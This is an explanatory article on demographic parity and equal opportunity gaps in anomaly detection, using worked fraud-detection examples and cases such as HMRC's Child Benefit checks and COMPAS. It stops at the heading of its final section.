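# Demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps in anomaly detection, and why unequal base rates set them against each other

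## Anomaly flags, groups and base rates

Anomaly detection, or outlier detection, uses statistical and machine-learning methods to find the cases in a data set that differ markedly from the rest. Banks use it to look for fraudulent payments, security teams for intruders, and public agencies for false claims. Often the cases are people, or their accounts and payments, and then it matters whether the detector treats different groups of people alike.

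The demographic parity gap, a common measure, compares how often the detector flags members of each group. The equal opportunity gap, also common, compares how often it catches the people in each group who are actual targets, such as fraudsters or intruders. When fraud, for example, is more common in one group than in the other, a detector can show no gap on one measure and a clear gap on the other simply because of the arithmetic.

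### From scores to flags

An anomaly detector uses the recorded features of each case to give it an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual cases. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) surveys the main families of methods, which differ in how they measure unusualness. Some estimate how normal data are distributed and give high scores to improbable cases. Others draw a boundary around the normal cases, and others compress each case, try to rebuild it, and use the size of the error as the score. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) explains Isolation Forest, a popular method that repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value of that feature. Points in sparse regions end up alone after a few splits, so the algorithm marks a point as anomalous if isolating it takes few splits on average.

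None of these methods needs a list of past frauds to learn from. According to Yuan and Wu, most detectors have to train on unlabelled data because anomalies are so rare. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the security company CrowdStrike to find people misusing the company's products. The team collected labels from earlier alerts that had proved right, threat-hunting tickets, attacks that colleagues staged on internal accounts, and manual investigations. Confirmed abuse was still so rare that they chose a method that doesn't need labels.

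A case is flagged (1) if its anomaly score passes a threshold and not flagged (0) otherwise. An operator with plenty of labelled cases could choose the threshold that works best on them, but *K^4* (2025), a paper on finding anomalies in computer logs, calls this "an unrealistic luxury in real deployments". The simple substitute is to flag every case that scores above a fixed percentile of the training scores, such as the 95th. Isolation Forest has a similar setting, the contamination factor, which marks 5% of the data as anomalies when set to 0.05. The operator has to choose this number in advance, although the true share of anomalies is generally unknown in practice.

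The number of flags can therefore depend on staffing as much as on the amount of wrongdoing. Drew and colleagues compared settings on historical data. Marking 20% of events would have caught all the known malicious ones, while marking 2.5% or fewer would have caught 40% of them. They present the choice of setting as a way to balance detection against analysts' available time.

### What a flag does to a person

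These flags can lead a bank to hold a payment for a fraud check, an online service to suspend an account, or a tax office to pick a return for audit. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) describes the usual arrangement as a form of policing, in which the detector flags cases as risky and human experts then stop, question or audit the people concerned. Sometimes the sanction comes before any human review. Yuan and Wu give the example of an algorithm automatically suspending a bank account, and they urge extreme caution in labelling anyone an anomaly.

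A suspension can be costly, whatever triggers it. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 inside and nearly ruined his business. Eighteen months later he was still suing to get the money back. Suspensions are also numerous. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its staff design the detection and monitoring tools it uses for enforcement, though these may not be anomaly detectors.

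The best-documented recent case is an attempt by the UK tax authority, HMRC, to find people who were still claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad, described in the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office matched claimants against airline data and picked out those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. This was a matching rule, not an anomaly detector, but it had the same kind of consequences for the people it picked out. In the first rollout, in 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, suspended payments immediately and asked claimants to prove that they lived in the UK. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, and that another 59%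 either proved eligible or were dropped because payroll records showed work in the UK. *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning.

This reverses the usual sense of a "positive" outcome. Most research on fairness in machine learning developed around decisions such as hiring and lending, where a positive decision gives someone a job or a loan. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, call such decisions assistive and contrast them with punitive ones, the kind that anomaly detection usually serves. In lending, the group with the lower rate of positive decisions has grounds for complaint, whereas in fraud detection the group with the higher rate does. A flag does help a customer whose account has been taken over by an intruder, one of the abuses that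 Drew and colleagues look for. For most people, though, a flag brings delay or suspicion, and those who have done nothing wrong get no benefit from it.

### The basic rates

Each member of a group is either a true anomaly, meaning a case the operator wants to find, or a normal case, and the detector either flags them or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. In an invented population of 10,000 people, group A has 8,000 members, 2% of whom are committing fraud, and group B has 2,000 members, 6% of whom are. In each group, the detector catches 75% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people.

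| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True anomalies | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Normal cases | 392 | 7,448 | 7,840 |
| Total | 512 | 7,488 | 8,000 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True anomalies | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Normal cases | 94 | 1,786 | 1,880 |
| Total | 184 | 1,816 | 2,000 |

Five rates summarise each table. They differ in which cells they count and in what they divide by.

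| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | true anomalies ÷ all members | 160 ÷ 8,000 = 2% | 120 ÷ 2,000 = 6% |
| Flag rate | flagged members ÷ all members | 512 ÷ 8,000 = 6.4% | 184 ÷ 2,000 = 9.2% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | flagged true anomalies ÷ all true anomalies | 120 ÷ 160 = 75% | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged normal cases ÷ all normal cases | 392 ÷ 7,840 = 5% | 94 ÷ 1,880 = 5% |
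| Precision | flagged true anomalies ÷ all flagged members | 120 ÷ 512 = 23.4% | 90 ÷ 184 = 48.9% |

In the notation of Shekhar and colleagues, *Y* = 1 marks a true anomaly and *O* = 1 marks a flag. A group's base rate is P(*Y* = 1 | group), the probability that a member is a true anomaly, and its flag rate is P(*O* = 1 | group). The true positive rate is P(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group), and precision is P(*Y* = 1 | *O* = 1, group).

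Most flags can be false even when the false positive rate is low. In group A, the detector flags only 5% of honest people, yet they receive 392 of the group's 512 flags, or 77%. Honest people outnumber fraudsters there by 49 to 1, so even 5% of them is more people than the fraudsters it flags. The detector is still far better than chance. Shekhar and colleagues' minimum standard for usefulness is that precision should exceed the base rate, which is the precision expected from picking people at random. Precision is nearly 12 times the base rate in group A and about 8 times in group B.

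Overall accuracy is a poor guide in anomaly detection, as Yuan and Wu note. The detector in the example classifies 94.4% of the 10,000 people correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would score 97.2% and catch no fraud.

The same 696 flags give an equal opportunity gap of 0 and a demographic parity gap of 2.8 percentage points. In the table of rates, the true positive rates are equal, but the flag rate is 6.4% in group A and 9.2% in group B. A member of group B could object that people in the group are 44% more likely to be flagged than people in group A. The operator could answer that an honest person has a 5% chance of being flagged in either group, and a fraudster has a 75% chance. Both are right, because group B has a larger share of fraudsters.

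### Small groups and missing labels

The example assumes that honest people in the two groups are equally likely to look suspicious, which may not hold for a real detector. Anomaly detectors give high scores to rare cases, which their users hope are also the risky ones. Members of a small group can be rare for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. Shekhar and colleagues describe this as a conflation of statistical minorities, the unusual data points a detector is meant to find, with societal minorities, such as small ethnic or age groups. In simulated data with two groups, they showed that as one group became smaller relative to the other, its anomaly scores rose and the detector flagged its members comparatively more often. They add that when the number of investigations is limited, too much attention to the minority also means too little to the majority.

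Deleting the group label does not solve the problem, because other features, such as a person's postcode, partly encode group membership. Each such feature gives members of a small group another way to stand out. Non-demographic features can also have this effect. At CrowdStrike, a customer's use of an uncommon but legitimate VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another network, could raise the anomaly score. Drew and colleagues therefore combined the score with risk factors that human investigators had ranked by seriousness.

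Something similar happened to Child Benefit claimants in Northern Ireland, although the cause was incomplete data rather than rarity. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland, across the land border. Dunton explained that the Home Office data captured only the outward journey, so an ordinary trip looked like emigration. For the second rollout, HMRC excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland.

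A high flag rate can thus result from more fraud or from more false alarms, and the flags alone are not enough to tell which. Suppose that group B's base rate were 2%, the same as group A's, so that 40 of its 2,000 members were fraudsters. A detector that caught 30 of them, still 75%, and wrongly flagged 154 of the 1,960 honest members would again produce 184 flags and a flag rate of 9.2%. But group B's false positive rate would now be 7.9% instead of 5%, and the whole difference in flag rates between the groups would come from honest members being wrongly flagged.

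Investigators who checked all 184 flags could tell the two situations apart, because they would confirm 90 frauds in one and 30 in the other. Unflagged cases are harder to learn about, since investigators rarely have a reason to open them. This also makes base rates uncertain. Ding and colleagues point out that true anomalies can appear rarer in one group because the measuring instrument detects them poorly there, because people in that group are better at hiding, or because the anomalies really are rarer.

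Missing labels make the equal opportunity gap harder to measure than the demographic parity gap. An auditor can calculate the flag rates of 6.4% and 9.2% from just the flags and each person's group. To calculate the true positive rates, the auditor also needs to know about the fraudsters the detector missed, 40 in group A and 30 in group B. In practice, auditors rarely have a list of them.

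## The demographic parity gap: comparing how often groups are flagged

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' flag rates, or 9.2% − 6.4% = 2.8 percentage points in the running example. In symbols:

demographic parity gap = P(*O* = 1 | group B) − P(*O* = 1 | group A)

A detector satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, if the gap is zero. Many papers report only the gap's absolute value, so readers can't tell which group the detector flags more often.

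The usual reference for the definition is *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), which deals with classifiers in general, such as one that chooses which credit-card offer to show a website's visitors. Its definition uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' probabilities for each outcome. A classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if this distance is at most ε. A detector has only two outcomes, so a group flagged 2.8 points more often is left unflagged 2.8 points less often. The total variation distance is then half of 2.8 + 2.8, or 2.8 points, which equals the demographic parity gap.

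Papers from 2009 and 2010 already used this quantity under other names, such as "discrimination score". *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) cites these papers and calls the quantity the most popular measure in early work on the subject.

### Difference and ratio

An auditor can also divide one flag rate by the other. In the running example the ratio is 9.2 ÷ 6.4 = 1.44, or 0.70 if inverted. US employment practice uses a ratio in the "four-fifths rule", under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is below four-fifths of another's. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) traces the rule to guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission introduced in 1978. The four-fifths threshold is only a rule of thumb, but the paper cites research showing that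 vendors of hiring algorithms treat it as a hard limit.

The result of the four-fifths rule depends on whether it is applied to the people flagged or the people not flagged. Group A's flag rate of 6.4% is 70% of group B's 9.2%, which is below the rule's 80% threshold and fails. But a job offer is welcome and a flag usually isn't, so the closer equivalent of the hiring rate is the share of people not flagged, which is 93.6% in group A and 90.8% in group B. Group B's share is 97% of group A's, which passes easily. The difference between the groups is 2.8 percentage points in both comparisons.

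The difference between two groups' flag rates and the ratio of those rates diverge most when flags are rare, as they usually are in anomaly detection. Suppose a bank's detector flags 0.1% of customers in one group and 0.4% in another. Customers in the second group face four times the risk of a held payment, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to one point would pass any detector that flagged fewer than 1% of each group. Flag rates of 40.0% and 40.3% have the same difference, but a ratio of only 1.01. The difference gives the number of extra people flagged, 3 in every 1,000, while the ratio gives how many times as often one group is flagged as the other. Ratios are unstable when counts are small. If the 0.1% is a single customer in 1,000, one more flag in that group halves the ratio.

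Žliobaitė proposed a compromise, the normalised difference, which divides the difference in flag rates by the largest difference possible at the same overall flag rate. If two groups of equal size have flag rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, the largest possible difference is 0.5 percentage points, with every flag in one group, so the normalised difference is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. For flag rates of 40.0% and 40.3%, it is under 0.5%. In the running example, the difference is 2.8 percentage points. If all 696 flags had fallen on group B, the difference would have been 34.8 points, so the normalised difference is 2.8 ÷ 34.8, or 8%.

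### The make-up of the flagged set

Equal flag rates mean that the flagged set has the same mix of groups as the population. The proof takes two lines:

1. By Bayes' rule, P(group B | *O* = 1) = P(*O* = 1 | group B) × P(group B) ÷ P(*O* = 1).
2. If the flag rates are equal, P(*O* = 1 | group B) = P(*O* = 1). These two terms cancel, which leaves P(group B | *O* = 1) = P(group B).

Conversely, if group B's share of the flags matches its share of the population, both groups have the same flag rate as the population overall.

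In the running example, group B makes up 20% of the population but 26.4% of the flagged set (184 of 696). With the same total, parity would mean about 557 flags in group A and 139 in group B. An auditor can check this with just a list of flagged people and the population's make-up, and some public bodies test for parity this way. Dwork and colleagues also note that, under parity, learning that someone was flagged gives no information about which group they belong to.

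### Thresholds and whole score distributions

A detector's demographic parity gap can change when its threshold moves. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two members of one group score 0.35 and 0.55, and two members of another score 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 flags one person in each group, so the gap is zero. A threshold of 0.6 flags only the person who scored 0.65, so the gap is 50 percentage points (the paper prints 0.67, apparently by mistake). An operator who moves the threshold to suit staffing can therefore create a gap without otherwise changing the detector.

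Some versions of the measure therefore use the anomaly scores themselves. The strictest version requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups, which *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls "strong" demographic parity. A weaker version, according to *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), requires only the average score, and possibly the variance, to match. Papers do not always make clear which measure they use. For example, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same symbol for the gap in scores and the gap in binary decisions.

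Comparing average scores can miss large differences in how often groups are flagged. In another example from Han and colleagues, four members of one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six members of the other group score 0.5, so both groups average 0.5. Yet a threshold of 0.45 flags one in five in the first group and everyone in the second, and a threshold of 0.8 flags one in five in the first and nobody in the second. The correlation between score and group also misses these differences, because with two groups it is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

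The problem also appears in real data. Han and colleagues trained income predictors on Adult, a standard data set of census records, and compared men with women. Penalising the gap in average scores during training cut that gap from 25.9 to 1.3 points, but the gap in binary decisions fell only from 21.8 to 15.6.

Žliobaitė also describes a rank-based version, the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Equal distributions give 50%. In the example with matching averages, the first group outscores the second 20% of the time, so this version catches the difference. But it can miss differences in spread. If one group's scores bunch in the middle while half of the other's lie above them and half below, the result is 50%, although a high threshold would flag only the second group.

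The area between two groups' cumulative curves reflects all these differences and is zero only if the groups' score distributions are identical. A group's cumulative curve shows the share of members who score at or below each threshold. The vertical distance between the curves at a threshold is the demographic parity gap there, so if scores run from 0 to 1, the area between the curves is the average gap over all thresholds. Han and colleagues show that this area also equals a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in score that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the example with matching averages, four-fifths of the first group would have to move up by 0.1 and one-fifth down by 0.4, for an average change of 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.

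The area is less useful for anomaly detection because most of the thresholds it covers would never be used. If two groups' scores differ only in the top 1%, the area cannot exceed 0.01, even if the actual threshold flags one group many times as often as the other. Stretching the scale also changes the area, and the scale of an anomaly score is often arbitrary. Han and colleagues offer a second measure, the area between the two density curves, which is unaffected by stretching but treats a tiny shift in scores like a large one. When the threshold is fixed, the plain gap at that threshold is more informative than any of these measures. If the threshold may change, an auditor can compute the gap at several realistic values.

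### Bias amplification

If base rates differ, even a good detector will usually have different flag rates. For such cases Ding and colleagues recommend bias amplification, which divides the ratio of flag rates by the ratio of base rates:

bias amplification = (9.2% ÷ 6.4%) ÷ (6% ÷ 2%) = 1.44 ÷ 3 = 0.48

A value of 1 means that flag rates differ between the groups by the same factor as base rates. Flag rates differ by a larger factor than base rates when the value is above 1, and by a smaller factor when it is below 1. Group B has three times group A's base rate but only 1.44 times its flag rate.

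The detector has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, so it is not more lenient toward group B. It correctly flags 1.5% of group A and 4.5% of group B, a threefold difference. But false alarms add 4.9 points to group A's flag rate and 4.7 to group B's, and these nearly equal additions bring the ratio between the total flag rates below three. With no false alarms, the detector would score exactly 1.

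Calculating bias amplification also requires knowing the base rates. If group B's base rate were 2%, like group A's, the same flags would give 1.44 ÷ 1 = 1.44, a sign of exaggeration instead of understatement. An auditor who does not know which base rate is right therefore cannot tell whether the flags exaggerate or understate the difference between the groups.

### Arguments over equal flag rates

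Many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity because it needs no labels, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026). Corrupted labels therefore cannot distort it. If investigators had searched group B harder for years, its recorded fraud rate would be too high, and measures based on those records would be wrong too, but the flag rates would still be 6.4% and 9.2%. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, trained their model towards parity partly for this reason, though they were considering benefits such as loans.

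Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so it doesn't account for real differences between groups. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) reports the objection that even a perfect predictor violates parity when base rates differ. In the running example, a perfect detector would flag 2% of group A and 6% of group B, a gap of 4 points, which is larger than the actual detector's 2.8. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise comparing base rates before relying on parity, but this is difficult for anyone who chose parity because they lacked reliable labels.

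Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on why the groups differ. Hertweck and colleagues examine an earlier argument that parity is appropriate when faulty measurement makes similar groups look different, but not when the data are accurate. The incomplete travel records that made Northern Ireland claimants look like emigrants are an example of such faulty measurement. A natural extension of the argument would also require parity where unjust social conditions had caused a real difference. But Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to this extension and conclude that the origin of a difference cannot by itself determine whether parity is appropriate.

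Shekhar and colleagues defend parity with luck egalitarianism, a family of theories that aim to offset the effects of bad luck. They argue that race is a matter of luck, so nobody should come under more suspicion because of it. Ding and colleagues consider equal rates of help a reasonable default when there is no reason to think one group more deserving, but say that different rates of punishment could be appropriate when there is evidence that base rates differ. The luck argument is most persuasive when honest people in one group face more false alarms, as they would if group B's false positive rate were 7.9% instead of 5%.

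Parity also limits over-policing. Shekhar and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which investigators find more wrongdoing in the group they investigate more, and those findings then train the next model to target that group again. Equal flag rates would hold group B to 139 investigations instead of 184. This would be less efficient, since the operator would move 45 investigations from a group in which nearly half the flags are correct to one in which fewer than a quarter are. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) answers this objection by citing a review that called the efficiency case against affirmative action "weak at best", but that conclusion may not carry over to fraud investigations.

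Another objection is that parity permits what Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness". An operator could flag 696 of the 10,000 people at random and expect equal flag rates across groups, but would catch only about 19 fraudsters instead of 210. Other fairness measures have the same weakness. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that random guessing also satisfies equalised odds, the stricter condition that true and false positive rates both match across groups. A fairness measure should therefore be used alongside a measure of detection performance.

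That reply does not cover a detector that is accurate for one group and random for the other. Suppose the operator flags 557 people in group A, including 120 of its 160 fraudsters, and flags 139 members of group B at random. The demographic parity gap is zero. But the random selection catches only about 8 of group B's 120 fraudsters and flags about 131 honest members, compared with 94 under the original detector, so parity has made things worse for honest people in the group it was meant to protect. Comparing the true positive rates, 75% in group A and about 7% in group B, would expose the problem, but that requires labels. Shekhar and colleagues had none, so they designed their detector, FairOD, to keep each group's members in the order in which an ordinary detector ranks them. This helps only if the original ranking was good in both groups.

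Parity between two groups also does not ensure that flags are spread evenly within each group. Dwork and colleagues call the abuse of this limitation "subset targeting". For example, all 139 flags in group B could fall on 500 members from one neighbourhood, who would then have a flag rate of 28% while the gap between groups A and B stayed at zero. An auditor can compute the gap for smaller groups too, but only for those that someone has thought to define, and their flag rates are less reliable because they contain fewer people.

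## The equal opportunity gap: comparing how often true anomalies are caught

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates. In symbols:

equal opportunity gap = P(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group B) − P(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group A)

In the running example the gap is 75% − 75% = 0, so fraudsters in both groups are equally likely to be caught. If the detector caught only 60 of group B's 120 fraudsters, the gap would be 50% − 75% = −25 percentage points. Many papers drop the sign, but *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) keeps it to show which group has the higher rate.

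Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the measure as an alternative to demographic parity. They had in mind decisions such as loans, where *Y* = 1 marks an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying. Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. It sets no condition for people who would default. Unlike demographic parity, it allows a perfect predictor even when base rates differ.

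Researchers use the same formula in anomaly detection. Shekhar and colleagues call it "group fidelity" and explain that the word "opportunity" comes from settings where a positive decision brings something good, such as a job. *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original name, although the anomalous social-network users it discusses may face investigation or permanent suspension.

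### Who a gap harms

With a gap of −25 points, group B's fraudsters benefit because 60 of them escape instead of 30. Group A's fraudsters are treated unequally, since they are caught more often, but they are not falsely accused. Whether anyone in group B suffers depends on who pays for the missed frauds. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes fraudsters who open bank accounts under stolen or invented identities and quickly use up the credit. The bank bears the costs, so a low true positive rate in one group does not directly cost that group's honest members money.

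A lower true positive rate harms a group when its members are also the victims. If group B's fraudsters mostly cheat other members of the group, a detector that catches half of them instead of three-quarters gives those members less protection. The recorded group may also be the victim's rather than the fraudster's. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters have an incentive to impersonate older people, because banks give older applicants larger lines of credit. The age on such an application would be that of the person impersonated, so a lower true positive rate for older applicants would mean that the bank was worse at stopping the misuse of older people's identities.

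In medical screening, a flag leads to treatment, and missing an ill person harms them. If the true positive rate is 75% in one group and 50% in another, the test misses a quarter of the ill people in the first group and half in the second. *FairLRF* (2025) compares true positive rates in its disease diagnosis experiments because fairness for positive cases usually matters more in diagnosis.

*Case Study* (2020) deals with predictions of who will reoffend. Courts might use such predictions to deny bail, but in this case they guided offers of social services, so the researchers focused on people the programme missed rather than on false alarms. Because the programme could help only a few people, it would miss nearly everyone in every group, and the researchers found it easier to compare true positive rates than miss rates. If a programme reaches 2% of the people in need in one group and 4%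 in another, the miss rates of 98% and 96% look similar, but people in need in the second group are twice as likely to get help. The same applies to anomaly detectors whose operators can investigate only a few cases.

### False alarms and equalised odds

The equal opportunity gap does not measure how often honest people are wrongly flagged. If the detector still catches 75% of fraudsters in both groups but wrongly flags 15% of group B's honest members instead of 5%, the gap remains zero.

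| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged (TPR) | 120 of 160 (75%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Honest members flagged (FPR) | 392 of 7,840 (5%) | 282 of 1,880 (15%) |
| Flag rate | 6.4% | 18.6% |
| Precision | 23.4% | 24.2% |

The equal opportunity gap is still zero, although honest people in group B are three times as likely to be flagged. Jesus and colleagues found a disparity of this size when they trained 100 versions of LightGBM, an algorithm that learns from labelled cases, on synthetic data modelled on a real bank's account applications. The versions that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag a legitimate applicant over 50 as a younger one.

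Predictive equality is the condition that false positive rates match across groups:

P(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 0, group A) = P(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 0, group B)

Predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates, does not account for missed cases, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out. A detector could satisfy it by flagging 5% of honest people in each group, yet catch 75% of one group's fraudsters and hardly any of the other's. Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues defined alongside equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates as well. They also show that it holds at every threshold if fraudsters' anomaly scores have the same distribution in both groups and honest people's scores do too.

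The loan example suggests a reason to prefer predictive equality when a flag is a punishment. Hardt and colleagues wanted people who qualify for a good outcome to have an equal chance of getting it. In fraud detection, the good outcome is not being flagged, and honest people are the ones who qualify. This reasoning therefore supports equal false positive rates, although the formula from lending would equalize true positive rates if applied directly to fraud flags. *Machine learning fairness notions* likewise recommends equal opportunity where a positive decision is desirable, as in hiring, and predictive equality where it isn't, as in firing. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) applies this to bank accounts, where a false positive shuts out a legitimate customer and a false negative costs the bank money.

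*Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing fairness, recommends comparing groups' false positive rates and false discovery rates when decisions are punitive. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The two comparisons can give different results. In the table above, the false positive rate is three times as high in group B as in group A, but the false discovery rates are almost equal, at 77% in group A and 76% in group B.

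### The dispute over equal false positive rates

The operator could defend the detector in the table by pointing to its precision. A flagged person is about as likely to be a fraudster in group B as in group A, so a flag is about equally strong evidence in both. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, generalises this defence, arguing that equal false positive rates are irrelevant to fairness.

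Long's main case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Yet the scores were calibrated, which means that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested whatever their race. The base rate of rearrest was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to Long, a calibrated score with a single threshold produces a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. More of that group's members score above the threshold, including some who are not rearrested, and the false positive rate is calculated over fewer people because fewer members of the group avoid rearrest.

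Long shows the same effect with a morally neutral example. The organisers of a caving trip exclude people with long strides because they are probably too tall. Among people who would have fitted, they wrongly exclude 40 of 80 men (50%) and 20 of 100 women (20%). A given stride length predicts height equally well for both sexes, but the error rates differ because more men are tall.

Equalising the false positive rates would require separate thresholds. In the fraud example, the operator would raise group B's threshold until the detector flagged only 5% of the group's honest members. Some people in group B would then go unflagged even though they looked as suspicious as people flagged in group A. The detector would probably also catch fewer of group B's fraudsters, which would create an equal opportunity gap.

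Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the effects of such a change using data from the same county. They compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants before trial. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, a single risk threshold would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Thresholds that equalised these rates would have led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants. Of the people detained under those thresholds, 14% would have been low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.

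The objection also applies to the equal opportunity gap. If group A's fraudsters are reckless and group B's are careful, a single threshold will catch a larger share of group A's even if the scores are accurate. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Hedden, in which an algorithm applies one threshold to people in two rooms. False positive and false negative rates will often differ between the rooms, but this does not seem unfair. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) mentions an adjusted true positive rate, which Hegarty and colleagues proposed to account for differences in risk between groups.

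Long's argument is weaker for anomaly detectors because it depends on a score meaning the same thing in every group. Honest members of a small group may get high anomaly scores just because they are rare. In the earlier variation where both groups had a base rate of 2% and group B's false positive rate was 7.9%, only 16% of group B's flags were correct, compared with 23% of group A's. If rarity had inflated group B's scores, the detector would be unfair by Long's own standard, which requires calibration.

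Calibration can also hide poor predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, oppose equalising error rates, but they warn that a bank could base its risk estimates on neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. The estimates could be calibrated, and the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy people in poor areas. Similarly, a detector might flag 15% of group B's honest members only because the operator has too little information to tell them from fraudsters. Hardt and colleagues see this as a reason to require equalised odds, which shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the operator, who can respond by collecting better data. A gap in false positive rates is therefore worth investigating even if it isn't proof of unfairness. Long's objection is most convincing when better data would not reduce the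 gap.

### Confusing names

The names of these measures vary so much that readers need to check the formulas. Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024), who introduce the FairGAD benchmark in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, call the difference in true positive rates "Equality of Odds". Chang and colleagues call the same difference by its usual name, equal opportunity. For the detector that flags 15% of group B's honest members, FairGAD's "Equality of Odds" would be zero, even though the groups' false positive rates differ by 10 points, which violates equalised odds.

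The abbreviation "EOD" is also ambiguous: it stands for equalised odds in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and for equal opportunity difference in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026). *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) uses the name "equal opportunity" for a formula that compares false positive rates.

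The meaning of equal opportunity also depends on which prediction counts as positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines systems that identify struggling students, but its positive class is "predicted successful". Its true positive rate is the share of successful students whom the system does not flag, so equal opportunity in that paper is the same as predictive equality for flags.

A metric with a familiar name can also have an unusual denominator. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn test called "Equal Revocation of Opportunity", which checks whether false flags fall equally on different groups. Its "false positive rate" divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the size of the whole group, not by the number of normal cases in it. In the running example, this gives 4.9% for group A and 4.7% for group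 B, although the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest people in both. The discrepancy is small when anomalies are rare and grows with the difference in base rates.

### Ranking as a substitute for labels

As a substitute for labels, FairOD uses the ranking from an ordinary detector, which Shekhar and colleagues call the base detector, and keeps each group's members in that order. An adjusted detector may flag more or fewer people in a group, but it should take them from the top of that group's original list. If it flags 139 members of group B, they should be the 139 with the highest base scores rather than 139 chosen at random.

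The substitute relies on the base detector ranking each group accurately, with the riskiest members at the top. Suppose 150 honest members of group B regularly send money abroad, and the base detector scores this as so unusual that it ranks them all above the group's fraudsters. The adjusted detector keeps this order and flags the top 139, who are all honest, so it catches none of group B's fraudsters. If it still catches 120 of group A's 160, the equal opportunity gap is −75 points. A check on the ranking would still give a perfect result, because it compares the adjusted detector with the base detector rather than with who actually committed fraud.

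Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee equal true positive rates. Suppose the base detector ranks every fraudster above every honest person in both groups, and the operator can investigate 1% of each group, which is 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. All 100 flags are correct and the demographic parity gap is zero. But the detector catches 50% of group A's fraudsters and only 17% of group B's, because a larger share of group B are fraudsters. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that replacing true positive rates with rankings may remove the conflict with demographic parity, though they have not proved it. In this example, the operator can equalize flag rates without changing the rankings, but the equal opportunity gap is still −33 points.

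## Why unequal base rates drive the two gaps apart

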